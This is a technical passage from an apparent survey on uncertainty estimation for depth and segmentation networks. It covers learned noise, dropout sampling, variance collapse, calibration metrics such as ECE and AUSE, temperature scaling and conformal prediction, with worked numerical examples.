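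Suppose five passes give depths of 10.2, 9.8, 10.4, 9.6 and 10.0 m. Their mean is 10.0 m and their variance is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/5 = 0.08. If the mean predicted variance is 0.25, the total is 0.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.57 m. More training images of the same kind could at best remove the 0.08, which would lower the standard deviation to 0.50 m.

Dividing by T − 1 instead of T, as some papers do, raises the epistemic part from 0.08 to 0.10. The code has to exponentiate each log variance before averaging. For two passes with variances of 0.1 and 0.4, the correct mean is 0.25, while averaging the logs first gives 0.2.

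In Kendall and Gal's depth maps, the predicted noise was high for distant surfaces, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. The dropout variance was high for things that were rare in training, such as a person in an indoor scene. On Make3D it was highest beyond 70 m, where the dataset has no labels.

The division between the two parts is rougher than the formula suggests, because the loss trains σ² on whatever error remains, including error that a better model would not make. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes the predicted variance as absorbing all of the residual error, which is then labelled aleatoric. Kendall and Gal also noticed that a model with only one of the two uncertainties partly compensates for the missing one. In practice, σ² is best read as the typical error on similar training pixels.

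### Noise on class scores

A class label has no squared error, so Kendall and Gal put the noise on the raw scores that enter the softmax. For each pixel the network outputs a score and a noise level for every class. Training then works as follows:

1. Draw random noise T times and add it to the scores, scaled by the predicted noise levels.
2. Apply the softmax to each noisy copy.
3. Average the T probabilities of the labelled class.
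4. Use the negative logarithm of that average as the loss.

Only the last step of the network repeats, so the extra computation is small. The paper's formula is the log-likelihood, which training should maximise, so code that minimises a loss needs a minus sign.

Suppose the score for road is 2 higher than the score for footpath. The softmax gives road 88%, and the loss is 0.13 if the label is road and 2.13 if it is footpath. Now suppose noise moves the gap up or down by 4, to 6 or −2. Road then gets 99.8% or 12%, which averages 56%, and the loss becomes 0.58 for a road label and 0.82 for a footpath label. The noise greatly reduces the loss for a footpath label but somewhat increases it for a road label, so at this gap it lowers the average loss only if more than about a quarter of such pixels are labelled footpath. Like the variance in depth regression, the noise reduces the influence of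 conflicting labels.

However, the noise level is harder to determine here than in regression. A noise-free network with a gap of 0.23 between its scores also gives road a probability of 56%, and a single label isn't enough to tell close scores from noisy ones. In training, the way the network shares its weights across pixels separates the two cases. Kendall and Gal acknowledge that ordinary classifiers already have uncertainty that varies with the input. Their model also treats the noise as independent from pixel to pixel, a restriction that Monteiro and colleagues later removed.

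### Accuracy

Kendall and Gal tested learning the noise and sampling the model separately and together. They used DenseNet, with dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer and 50 sampling passes, except for segmentation on NYUv2, where they started from DeepLab-LargeFOV.

| Model | CamVid IoU | NYUv2 IoU | Make3D rel | Make3D rms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1% | 36.5% | 0.167 | 3.92 m |
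| With learned noise | 67.4% | 37.1% | 0.149 | 3.93 m |
| With dropout sampling | 67.2% | 36.7% | 0.162 | 3.87 m |
| With both | 67.5% | 37.3% | 0.149 | 4.08 m |

The segmentation gains are small, 0.4 points on CamVid and 0.8 on NYUv2. The paper does not report the spread across repeated training runs, so the CamVid gain could be due to chance. Learned noise helped more than sampling on both datasets. Sampling added only 0.1 points on CamVid, much as it did for SegNet-Basic.

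On Make3D, learned noise cut the relative error by 11%. With both learned noise and model sampling, the root-mean-square (rms) error rose by 4%. Loss attenuation is a likely reason. Predicted noise grows with distance, so training puts more weight on nearby pixels, which dominate the relative error, and less on distant ones, which dominate the rms error. If b is 0.5 m for a nearby pixel and 5 m for a distant one, the Laplace loss gives an error on the nearby pixel ten times the weight. This is mostly a good trade for a vehicle, because nearby obstacles matter first. Adding an uncertainty output also changes the predicted depths themselves, and can make them better or worse.

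### When high variance hides a hard pixel

Attenuation helps with noisy pixels but is harmful when a pixel is merely difficult. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) traced the harm to the gradient, which sets how strongly each pixel changes the weights. For the Gaussian loss, the gradient with respect to the predicted depth is (ŷ − y)/σ².

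Suppose an easy pixel has an error of 0.1 m and a variance of 0.01, and a hard one has an error of 2 m and a variance of 4, so each variance equals the squared error. The learned-variance loss gives gradients of 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the easy pixel and 2/4 = 0.5 for the hard one, whereas a plain squared-error loss would give 0.1 and 2. The gradient is therefore twenty times larger for the pixel that is already nearly correct. As that pixel improves, its variance falls and its weight grows further, while the hard pixel's error and variance stay large.

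They demonstrated this on a sine curve with almost no noise. A small network trained on squared error fitted the curve within 100,000 updates. The same network trained with the learned-variance loss had not fitted all of it after 10 million, and it predicted high noise for the part it had missed. Changing the optimiser did not help. In a simulated task of predicting how a pushed object moves, the loss also left a group of examples badly fitted, and these were the most important ones, where things interacted physically. On a street, the equivalent would be a distant, half-hidden cyclist whom the network learns to label as noisy.

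Their remedy, called β-NLL, multiplies each pixel's loss by σ^(2β), treated as a constant so that it contributes no gradient. The gradient for the depth becomes (ŷ − y)/σ^(2−2β). At β = 0 this is the original loss, and at β = 1 the depth learns as it would under squared error. At β = 0.5, the value they recommend, the easy and hard pixels above both get a gradient of 1. Implementing β-NLL takes one extra line in PyTorch. On the pushed-object task, β = 0.5 cut the root-mean-square error from 0.0192 to 0.0064.

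For depth the benefit was much smaller. Seitzer and colleagues trained a simplified version of a depth network called AdaBins on NYUv2.

| Loss | rel | rms | Log-likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance, β = 0 | 0.1094 | 0.385 m | −4.52 |
| Learned variance, β = 0.5 | 0.1093 | 0.379 m | −7.50 |
| Learned variance, β = 1 | 0.1088 | 0.385 m | −5.10 |
| Squared error | 0.1086 | 0.378 m | – |

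The learned-variance loss raises rms error by only 2% compared with squared error. Setting β = 0.5 removes most of that increase but makes the log-likelihood considerably worse. All the log-likelihoods are poor. If they are averages per pixel with depth in metres, a network that predicted a standard deviation of 0.38 m everywhere would score about −0.45, while a score of −4.52 corresponds to predicting 0.11 m everywhere. For depth, variances that are far too small are therefore a bigger problem than neglected pixels.

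### When the variance shrinks to nothing

A large network can fit its training depths almost perfectly. As its training errors approach zero, so does the best variance, and the network then predicts tiny variances for new images too, even though its errors on them are larger. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) describes this collapse and the opposite failure, in which slight regularisation of the mean makes the network predict a constant and attribute all other variation to noise. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the second failure by using separate sub-networks for the mean and the variance and regularising the variance more strongly. On a sine curve, this was enough to learn both the mean and the variance properly.

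Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, protect the mean by changing two gradients. They multiply the mean's gradient by the variance, which turns it back into the squared-error gradient. They also block the variance's gradient from reaching the layers that both outputs share. They prove that the mean then trains exactly as it would in a network with no variance output. They also criticise Seitzer and colleagues for recommending β = 0.5 without checking whether the variances were calibrated.

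Jordahn and colleagues compared these methods on molecules, tabular data and face photographs, and saw little sign of the neglect problem. As long as they trained each network until its mean prediction stopped improving, all the methods were similarly accurate. They suspect that earlier experiments stopped training when the validation likelihood was best, which happens before the mean has finished learning. Seitzer and colleagues worked mostly with small networks, and their larger depth network showed little neglect, so the two results are compatible.

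The shrinking variance, by contrast, was severe, and without a correction the likelihoods on test data were extremely poor. However, the predicted variances often still ranked the examples correctly, and multiplying them all by one constant, fitted on data kept out of training, restored the scale. This correction takes minutes, and a depth network with this loss should include it.

Their own method trains a network on the mean alone, freezes it, and then uses held-out data to fit a linear variance output to each layer. The final prediction averages the resulting distributions. The table shows their results for estimating a person's age from a photograph, with the competing methods already rescaled on held-out data.

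| Method | Mean error (years) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One constant variance | 4.88 | 3.43 |
| Learned variance | 4.86 | 3.37 |
| β-NLL | 4.87 | 3.32 |
| Stirn and colleagues | 4.88 | 3.60 |
| Jordahn and colleagues | 4.88 | 3.25 |

Here the method of Stirn and colleagues did worse than a constant variance, although it was among the best calibrated in their own tests. Jordahn and colleagues explain that a network trained only on the mean can discard information about noise. A depth network, for example, might produce the same final features for a shop window and a brick wall at the same distance, since only the distance affects its loss. Using the earlier layers, where the features of the two surfaces still differ, avoids this.

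The method suits large pretrained depth models because it doesn't retrain them. On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough for it to beat the networks that learned their variance during training. Neighbouring pixels have similar errors, so the equivalent for depth would be a few hundred varied images, but the experiments didn't include depth.

### Large pretrained depth models

Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, fine-tuned DepthAnythingV2, a depth model trained on millions of images, with the Gaussian loss and four other uncertainty methods. They called a pixel inaccurate if its predicted depth was off by a factor of 1.25 or more, and uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for that image. Random uncertainties would therefore mark about 50% of the inaccurate pixels as uncertain.

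The learned variance marked 83% to 91% of them on the indoor images of NYUv2, depending on the size of the model, and 62% to 71% on Cityscapes. It was the best of the five methods on both datasets, and nearly always the best on a set of household objects with synthetic training images and real test images. Its effect on the predicted depths varied, with rms error on NYUv2 and Cityscapes ranging from 1% lower to 8% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

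It failed on aerial photographs. With the smallest model, it marked only 24% of the inaccurate pixels as uncertain, which is worse than guessing, while the other four methods marked between 47% and 67%. Only about 2% of the pixels in that test were inaccurate, so the 24% is based on few errors. Landgraf and colleagues attribute the failure to the large depths, which make the loss values large, and they used the same training settings for every dataset. Dividing all depths by a typical value before training is an obvious thing to try.

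### Where to put dropout in a depth network

In *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth*, Rodríguez-Puigvert, Martínez-Cantín and Civera (2021) compared seven placements of dropout in a network that, like SegNet, has an encoder and a decoder. They used Kendall and Gal's combination with the Laplace loss, and trained on 210,000 synthetic indoor images from SceneNet and separately on NYUv2.

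Dropout after every encoder layer gave the best results of the seven. With a rate of 0.3 and 64 passes on SceneNet, its rms error was 0.640 m, compared with 0.678 m for dropout throughout the decoder. To score the uncertainty, they removed the most uncertain pixels step by step and measured how far the error on the remaining pixels exceeded the error under a perfect ordering. The score, where zero is best, was 0.099 for encoder dropout and 0.127 for decoder dropout. They argue that dropout only in the decoder misses uncertainty about the image features, the same limitation as in Bayesian PoseNet. Encoder dropout was also more accurate on NYUv2, but by a smaller margin, 0.618 m against 0.631 m.

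A dropout rate of 0.3 usually gave better depth estimates, while 0.5 usually gave better calibration. Results improved little beyond about 18 forward passes on SceneNet and about 32 on NYUv2.

All their models were overconfident. They drew prediction intervals at 100 confidence levels and measured the area between the stated confidence and the share of pixels whose true depth fell inside. If no interval contained the true depth, the area would be 0.5. On NYUv2 it was 0.13 to 0.15, but on SceneNet it was 0.48 to 0.50, so the intervals there missed almost every time. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the estimates as reasonably well calibrated. Part of the cause may be that they treated the Laplace scale as a Gaussian standard deviation, but this understates the standard deviation by only 29%, far too little to explain the whole error. Synthetic labels also contain no sensor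 noise, which would let the variances shrink further in training.

The ranking was still useful. They turned the depth maps of two overlapping images into point clouds and aligned the clouds to calculate how the camera had moved. Discarding the most uncertain 5% of points reduced the position error from 0.190 m to 0.179 m. Discarding 70% raised it to 0.238 m, because too few points remained.

Applying dropout only in the decoder is still common. *UfM* (2026), a method for estimating depth uncertainty over a sequence of images, uses a network with learned variance and ten decoder-dropout passes as its baseline.

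### Depth without measured depths

Laser-measured depths are expensive to collect, so many depth networks train on images alone. The network predicts a depth map for one view of a scene, and a geometric calculation uses this map to reconstruct that view from the pixels of a second one. The training loss is the photometric error, the difference between the real image and the reconstruction. With a stereo camera, calibration gives the offset between the views. With ordinary video, a second network has to learn the camera's motion at the same time, and the overall scale stays unknown.

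The learned-variance loss still applies, with the photometric error F in place of the depth error, giving F/u + log u, where u is the predicted uncertainty. But u then measures how badly the images match, which can differ from how wrong the depth is. On a stretch of evenly grey road, almost any depth reproduces the same grey, so the match is good and u is low even if the depth is wrong. Kendall and Gal expected a featureless wall to have high uncertainty, but this loss can give it low uncertainty. *UM-Depth* (2025) points out that a low photometric error at a wrong depth also trains the network towards that depth.

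Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, compared eleven uncertainty methods on KITTI, using the Monodepth2 network. For training on video, they proposed self-teaching, in which one network learns from images alone and a second network with the same design learns to reproduce the first one's depth maps, using the loss |d₂ − d₁|/σ + log σ. The camera motion no longer appears in the loss, so σ measures uncertainty in depth only.

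The table gives the relative error and the ranking gain. The ranking gain is the area between two curves of rms error, one for removing pixels at random and one for removing the most uncertain pixels first. A positive gain means that the uncertainty helps find errors.

| Method | Video: rel | Video: gain | Stereo: rel | Stereo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.090 | – | 0.085 | – |
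| Difference from the flipped image | 0.088 | 0.41 | 0.084 | 0.74 |
| Dropout, 8 passes | 0.101 | 0.94 | 0.129 | −2.17 |
| Learned photometric uncertainty | 0.091 | 0.92 | 0.085 | 2.40 |
| Self-teaching | 0.087 | 1.27 | 0.084 | 1.64 |

The best method depends on whether the camera motion is known in training. With stereo it is, so depth is the only unknown and the photometric uncertainty works very well, better than self-teaching. With video, the photometric uncertainty also reflects errors in the estimated motion, and self-teaching works better. Self-teaching also made the depths slightly more accurate in both cases, but it requires training twice.

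Dropout did badly. Its gain on video disappeared when error was measured as relative error, and on stereo, removing pixels by its uncertainty was worse than removing them at random. It also raised the relative error by half on stereo, and doubled it, from 0.084 to 0.172, when training combined video and stereo. Poggi and colleagues put dropout only in the decoder, the weaker placement in the 2021 comparison, but the choice changed the rms error there by only a few per cent, so placement alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Dropout results from supervised depth may therefore not carry over to networks trained on images alone.

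Later work extends both ideas. *CoProU-VO* (2025), which estimates camera motion from video, keeps the F/u + log u loss but combines the uncertainties of both images, since a moving car in either one can disrupt the match. *UM-Depth* has a student network predict the variance and uses it to mask unreliable regions while refining the depths. In *MonoProb* (2023), the teacher gives the student a probability distribution for each depth instead of a single value, and the student predicts a depth and its expected error in a single pass.

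A student network can learn its teacher's errors and be confident in them, which these scores may not detect. The student's σ is high where the teacher's depths are hard to predict from the image and low where they are easy to predict, even if they are wrong. If a teacher consistently predicted flat road where an obstacle stood, as MonoDepth did with the pasted fridge, its student would learn to do the same, with a small σ.

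## How to check that uncertainty is calibrated

Datasets do not record how uncertain a network should be about each pixel, so every check compares the network's stated uncertainty with its errors over many predictions. Some checks test calibration, which is whether the stated uncertainty matches the size or frequency of the errors, and others test ranking, which is whether more uncertain predictions tend to be less accurate. Good averages can hide errors on pedestrians or distant objects. The usual recalibration methods are reliable only when the images in use resemble those used to fit them.

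### Reliability plots and expected calibration error

A reliability plot for segmentation compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on labelled images that were not used in training. The confidence at each pixel is the probability of the network's chosen class. The plot groups pixels into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and shows the fraction of pixels classified correctly in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Every bin lies on the diagonal if the network is calibrated, and the bins fall below it if the network is overconfident.

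Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of pixels in bin m, n is the total number of pixels, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Here is an example with three occupied bins.

| Bin | Share of pixels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Adds to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.016 |
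| 0.8 to 0.9 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 5% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.0435. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, is 0.15.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used both measures to show that accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, and a far more accurate 110-layer network had one of 16.5%. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the likelihood of the test labels got worse. The shrinking variances in depth networks have a similar cause.

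The choice of bins affects the ECE. Segmentation networks give most pixels a confidence above 90%, so with ten equal bins the top one holds nearly everything. Suppose half of its pixels have 92% confidence and are right 97% of the time, and the other half have 98% confidence and are right 93% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every pixel's confidence is off by five points. Narrower bins near 100% would reveal the error. Guo and colleagues also point out that a reliability plot does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so it needs a histogram beside it.

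### Prediction intervals for depth and position

A depth network with a Gaussian output predicts a depth ŷ and a standard deviation σ. About 90% of true depths should fall inside its 90% interval, ŷ ± 1.645σ. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) measure the gap between stated and observed shares as an area, as Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues do, and call it the area under the calibration error curve (AUCE). For a predicted camera position x̂ with covariance matrix Σ, the interval becomes an ellipsoid, and 90% of true positions x should satisfy (x − x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̂) ≤ 6.25.

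Prediction intervals have to use the same distribution as the training loss. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution and the predicted standard deviation σ is exactly right, Gaussian intervals at 50% and 99% cover about 61% and 97% of the true depths. The calibration plot then shows an error caused by the wrong interval formula.

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, count the share of true values below each predicted quantile. For depth, this shows whether the errors fall on the near or far side, which matters in traffic. A 90% interval should miss about 5% of true depths on each side. If it misses 10% on the near side and none on the far side, its coverage is still 90%, but obstacles are closer than its lower limit twice as often as they should be.

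A depth network could pass the interval check by ignoring the image and predicting, at every pixel, the distribution of all depths in the dataset. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore also propose measuring sharpness, the average predicted variance. Of two calibrated networks, the one with the smaller average variance is more useful.

### Sparsification curves

A sparsification curve tests whether the predicted uncertainty ranks pixels by error. It plots the average error that remains as the most uncertain pixels are removed, as in Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues' depth experiments. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) compares this curve with an oracle curve, which is plotted by removing the pixels with the largest true errors first. Each network has its own oracle curve, and subtracting it makes networks easier to compare. The area between the two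 curves is the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE), where zero is best. *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) still calls AUSE the canonical quality measure for uncertainty in optical flow, the motion of each pixel between two frames.

Suppose four pixels have errors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 m, and the network is most uncertain about the third. Removing that pixel leaves errors of 1, 2 and 8 m, with a mean of 3.67 m. The oracle removes the 8 m pixel instead, which leaves a mean of 2.33 m, so the gap at this step is 1.33 m. If the network is next most uncertain about the 8 m pixel, the gap falls to zero at the second step.

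Multiplying or dividing every uncertainty by ten leaves the AUSE unchanged, because only their ranking affects it. Gustafsson and colleagues studied depth completion, which fills in a sparse laser depth map using a camera image. They trained on computer-generated streets and tested on real ones from KITTI. As they increased the number of dropout passes, the AUSE improved but the AUCE got steadily worse, so a team that measured only the AUSE would have concluded that more passes helped.

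The AUSE also depends on which pixels are ranked together. Gustafsson and colleagues pooled all the pixels of the evaluation set. Computing the AUSE for each image and averaging the results shows whether the uncertainty estimates identify the pixels with the largest errors within an image, but not whether they identify the images with the largest errors.

### Accurate when certain, uncertain when wrong

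A system that acts on a threshold needs to know how often confident predictions are right and how many wrong ones the threshold catches. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, measure both. They divide the label map into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A patch counts as accurate if more than half of its pixels are right, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds the average over the validation set. With n for the number of patches in each group,

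p(accurate | certain) = n(accurate, certain) / n(certain),

p(uncertain | inaccurate) = n(uncertain, inaccurate) / n(inaccurate).

A third score, PAvPU, is the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. The segmentation network DeepLab-v3+ was trained on Cityscapes, and its dropout versions had four dropout layers in the middle of the network.

| Network and uncertainty measure | Accurate given certain | Uncertain given inaccurate | PAvPU |
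|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax entropy | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.786 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.963 | 0.672 | 0.827 |
| Concrete dropout, predictive entropy | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.803 |
| Concrete dropout, mutual information | 0.967 | 0.707 | 0.853 |

With predictive entropy, the dropout network flagged 90% of the inaccurate patches and the ordinary network flagged 71%. The dropout network also flagged fewer patches overall, about 29% compared with the ordinary network's 38%, as calculated from the three scores in each row. However, about 72% of the patches the dropout network flagged were accurate.

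PAvPU is a poor guide to safety. It scores mutual information above predictive entropy, although mutual information missed 33% of the inaccurate patches and entropy missed 10%. The dropout rows imply that about 9% of patches were inaccurate, so a network that flagged no patches as uncertain would score about 0.91, higher than any row in the table. PAvPU also counts every accurate but uncertain patch as a failure, which conflicts with Mukhoti and Gal's starting point that an uncertain prediction may well be right. *Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) treats PAvPU as a surface over the accuracy and uncertainty thresholds, so a single reported value covers only one pair of thresholds.

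Mukhoti and Gal argue that ECE can't identify the better model. After they rescaled each network's scores using a single number fitted on the validation set, the ECE was 0.018 for the ordinary network, 0.016 for dropout and 0.017 for concrete dropout. Rescaling had largely removed the differences in calibration, but differences in how well the networks catch errors are much harder to repair afterwards. This is a reason to measure ranking as well as ECE, rather than instead of it.

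The two kinds of score disagree in newer models too. Landgraf and colleagues applied them to a segmentation network built on SAM2, counting a prediction as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for its image. On Cityscapes, the ordinary version had an ECE of only 0.95%, but 24% of its wrong predictions counted as certain. On NYUv2, it had the worst ECE of the five versions tested, 16.8%, but also the highest share of wrong predictions counted as uncertain, 81%.

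A threshold set separately for each image also hides a general decline in performance, because half of every image counts as certain by definition. On Cityscapes images with artificial rain, the network's mean IoU fell from 77% to 47%, but the probability of being accurate given certain stayed at 93%.

### What the Cambridge group measured

Kendall and Cipolla found that pose error rises with uncertainty, and Kendall and colleagues found that Bayesian SegNet's accuracy falls as uncertainty rises. These results show that uncertainty helps rank predictions by reliability, but neither paper tested whether a predicted uncertainty of 2 m goes with errors of about 2 m, or whether pixels labelled with 80% confidence are labelled correctly 80% of the time. The slope of error against uncertainty differs between PoseNet's scenes, which suggests that its predicted uncertainty would have failed such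 a test in at least some of them.

Kendall and Gal tested both the ranking and the calibration of their uncertainty estimates. In the ranking test, precision fell steadily as they included pixels with higher uncertainty. To check calibration in segmentation, they binned the predicted probabilities of all classes at all test pixels and plotted how often the classes in each bin were correct. For depth, they plotted how often the errors fell within various thresholds of the predicted distribution. Learned noise, dropout sampling and the combination of the two each reduced the mean squared distance from perfect calibration.

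The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so these plots show calibration only under familiar conditions. They don't show whether a network trained on CamVid would be calibrated on a snow-covered road.

The precision curves for learned noise and for dropout sampling were almost the same, apparently because either kind of uncertainty partly compensates when the other is missing. On familiar images, a single pass with a learned noise output ranks the pixels about as well as dropout sampling does, so a ranking test on those images gives little reason to run the extra passes that sampling requires. Justifying them would take evidence from unfamiliar images.

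### Errors that a good average hides

Suppose a network labels 1% of all pixels as pedestrian with 90% confidence, and only half of those labels are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4, but these pixels have a weight of only 0.01, so they add at most 0.004 to the expected calibration error (ECE). The SAM2 network's ECE of 0.0095 on Cityscapes could include two such failures.

Even the pedestrian pixels' 0.004 contribution to the ECE can disappear if the same bin also contains road pixels. Suppose road pixels make up 10% of all pixels and are right 94% of the time at 90% confidence. The bin's accuracy is then (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.94) / 0.11 = 90%, which matches its confidence exactly. Neither the ECE nor the maximum calibration error reveals the problem, but a separate reliability plot for pixels labelled pedestrian does.

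That plot leaves out pedestrians whom the network labels as road. Plotting the pedestrian probability at every pixel, whatever label the network chose, includes them. If 5% of the pixels with a predicted pedestrian probability of 1% are pedestrians, the predicted risk is five times too low. Kendall and Gal's plots include these small probabilities but pool them over all classes, so thousands of accurate 1% values for sky can outweigh any inaccurate ones for pedestrians.

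These plots should group pixels by the network's output, not by the true class. If a calibrated network gives 100 pixels a 60% probability of road and a 40% probability of pedestrian, 40 of them are pedestrians, and the network labels all 40 as road. A plot that groups pixels by true class would make the network seem 60% confident and always wrong on pedestrians, although its probabilities are exactly right.

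Depth intervals also need to be checked separately at different predicted distances. Suppose 80% of pixels have a predicted depth under 20 m, and their 90% intervals contain the true depth 95% of the time. For the more distant pixels, the intervals contain it only 70% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%, so the network looks perfectly calibrated, but its intervals for distant pixels miss the true depth three times as often as they should.

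Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each group, and the pixel count overstates how many are independent. The 500 validation images of Cityscapes contain about a billion pixels, but predictions for the pixels of one pedestrian tend to be right or wrong together. A million pedestrian pixels may come from a few hundred people. Randomly resampling whole images many times and recomputing the score each time gives a more realistic margin of error.

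### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a network's class scores by one number, T, before the softmax. If two classes have scores 5 apart, the softmax gives the higher one a probability of 99.3%. Setting T = 2 halves the gap and lowers that probability to 92.4%. The team chooses the T that gives the highest likelihood on held-out labelled images, which takes a fraction of a second. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so an ordinary network's accuracy does not change. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes the method as arguably the most common way to calibrate a network, and notes that the best T is usually above 1 because networks tend to be overconfident. In Mukhoti and Gal's experiment, the best T was 4.7 for the ordinary network and 3.1 for dropout.

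Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which multiplies the scores by a fitted matrix, raised the ECE to 25.5% because its roughly ten thousand parameters overfitted the validation set.

A single T can't correct errors that differ between classes. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) mentions a variant with one temperature per class, which needs enough validation examples of each class. For networks trained with class weights, such as SegNet, a simpler way to undo the distortion from the weights is to divide each class's probability by its training weight, then rescale the results to add up to one. In the earlier example with weights of 0.2 and 5, this turns 26% road and 74% cyclist back into 90% and 10%.

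A temperature T fitted on validation images stays the same when the distribution shifts. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Landgraf and colleagues' ordinary network had an ECE of 0.95% on normal Cityscapes images, 5.1% in artificial rain and 3.1% in artificial fog. Because the network was already well calibrated on the normal images, a temperature fitted on them would probably have been close to 1 and changed little in the rain. A method that is well calibrated in one kind of bad weather may also be poorly calibrated in another. When Landgraf and colleagues averaged predictions over altered copies of each image, the ECE was 0.8% in rain and 7.5% in fog.

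### Recalibrated regression

Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrate a regression network by learning a function R that maps each stated probability to the observed frequency. They fit R with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. If only 80 of 100 true values fall below the network's 95% quantiles, then R(0.95) = 0.80, and the system treats that quantile as the 80% quantile. To get a calibrated 95% quantile, it uses the stated probability that R maps to 0.95.

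*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* tests its recalibration method on Make3D with dropout, following Kendall and Gal's setup. The calibration error, the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies, fell from 0.055 to 0.024, and depth accuracy did not change. If the sum covers ten confidence levels, the typical gap fell from about 7 to 5 percentage points, a moderate improvement. On eight small datasets, recalibration reduced a dropout network's calibration error every time, for example from 0.102 to 0.021 on car fuel consumption. With Bayesian linear regression, which was already fairly well calibrated, it made calibration slightly worse on two of the eight.

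They fitted R on the training data and saw no significant overfitting, but they recommend a separate calibration set. Fitting R on the training data would work badly for a depth network that has nearly memorised its training depths, because its training errors are a poor guide to its errors on new images. R is also the same for every pixel. In the example with 95% coverage nearby and 70% far away, R would leave the 90% level as it is, so each distance band needs its own R.

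The recalibration map R keeps applying the same correction when conditions change. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that a recalibrated quantile can become worse than the original when the data shift. Suppose a network's intervals were too wide in clear weather, so R narrowed them. If errors grow in fog, the narrowed intervals will miss the true value more often than the original ones would have.

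### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns any network's output into intervals with guaranteed coverage. One version for depth works as follows:

1. Collect n images with measured depths that played no part in training, and pick one pixel at random from each.
2. Compute the score |y − ŷ| / σ for each of these pixels, where y is the true depth.
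3. Sort the scores and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the permitted share of misses, such as 0.1.
4. For a random pixel in a new image, report the interval ŷ ± qσ.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred images is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the hundred ranks. The interval contains the true depth whenever the rank is 90 or lower, so the coverage is at least 90%, even if the network is poor and the errors aren't Gaussian. A calibrated Gaussian network would give a q of about 1.64, so a q of 5 means that the predicted standard deviations are about three times too small.

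For segmentation, the score can be one minus the probability of the true class. The system then labels each pixel with the set of classes whose probability is at least 1 − q. An ambiguous pixel might get {road, pedestrian}.

The guarantee is an average over all images, so the intervals may cover 95% of near pixels but only 70% of distant ones. A team can get a separate guarantee for each class by computing q only from pixels that truly belong to it. For pedestrians at α = 0.01, the label set would then include "pedestrian" for at least 99% of pedestrian pixels, even if the network labels some of them as road. But if the network sometimes gives real pedestrians a probability of only 0.1%, the sets also have to include "pedestrian" for every road pixel to which it gives a pedestrian probability above 0.1%.

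Rare classes also limit how strict the guarantee can be. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 independent examples of the class, a 99% guarantee needs 99 and a 99.9% guarantee needs 999. With fewer, the required position falls past the end of the sorted list, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

A network calibrated on one set of images is not guaranteed to stay calibrated under distribution shift. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and the 90% intervals are exact on the calibration images. If the errors then double in heavy rain while σ stays the same, the intervals cover only about 59% of true depths, whereas coverage would stay at 90% if σ doubled too. Temperature scaling and recalibrated regression apply a fixed correction, so they also depend on the network's raw uncertainty rising in step with its errors.

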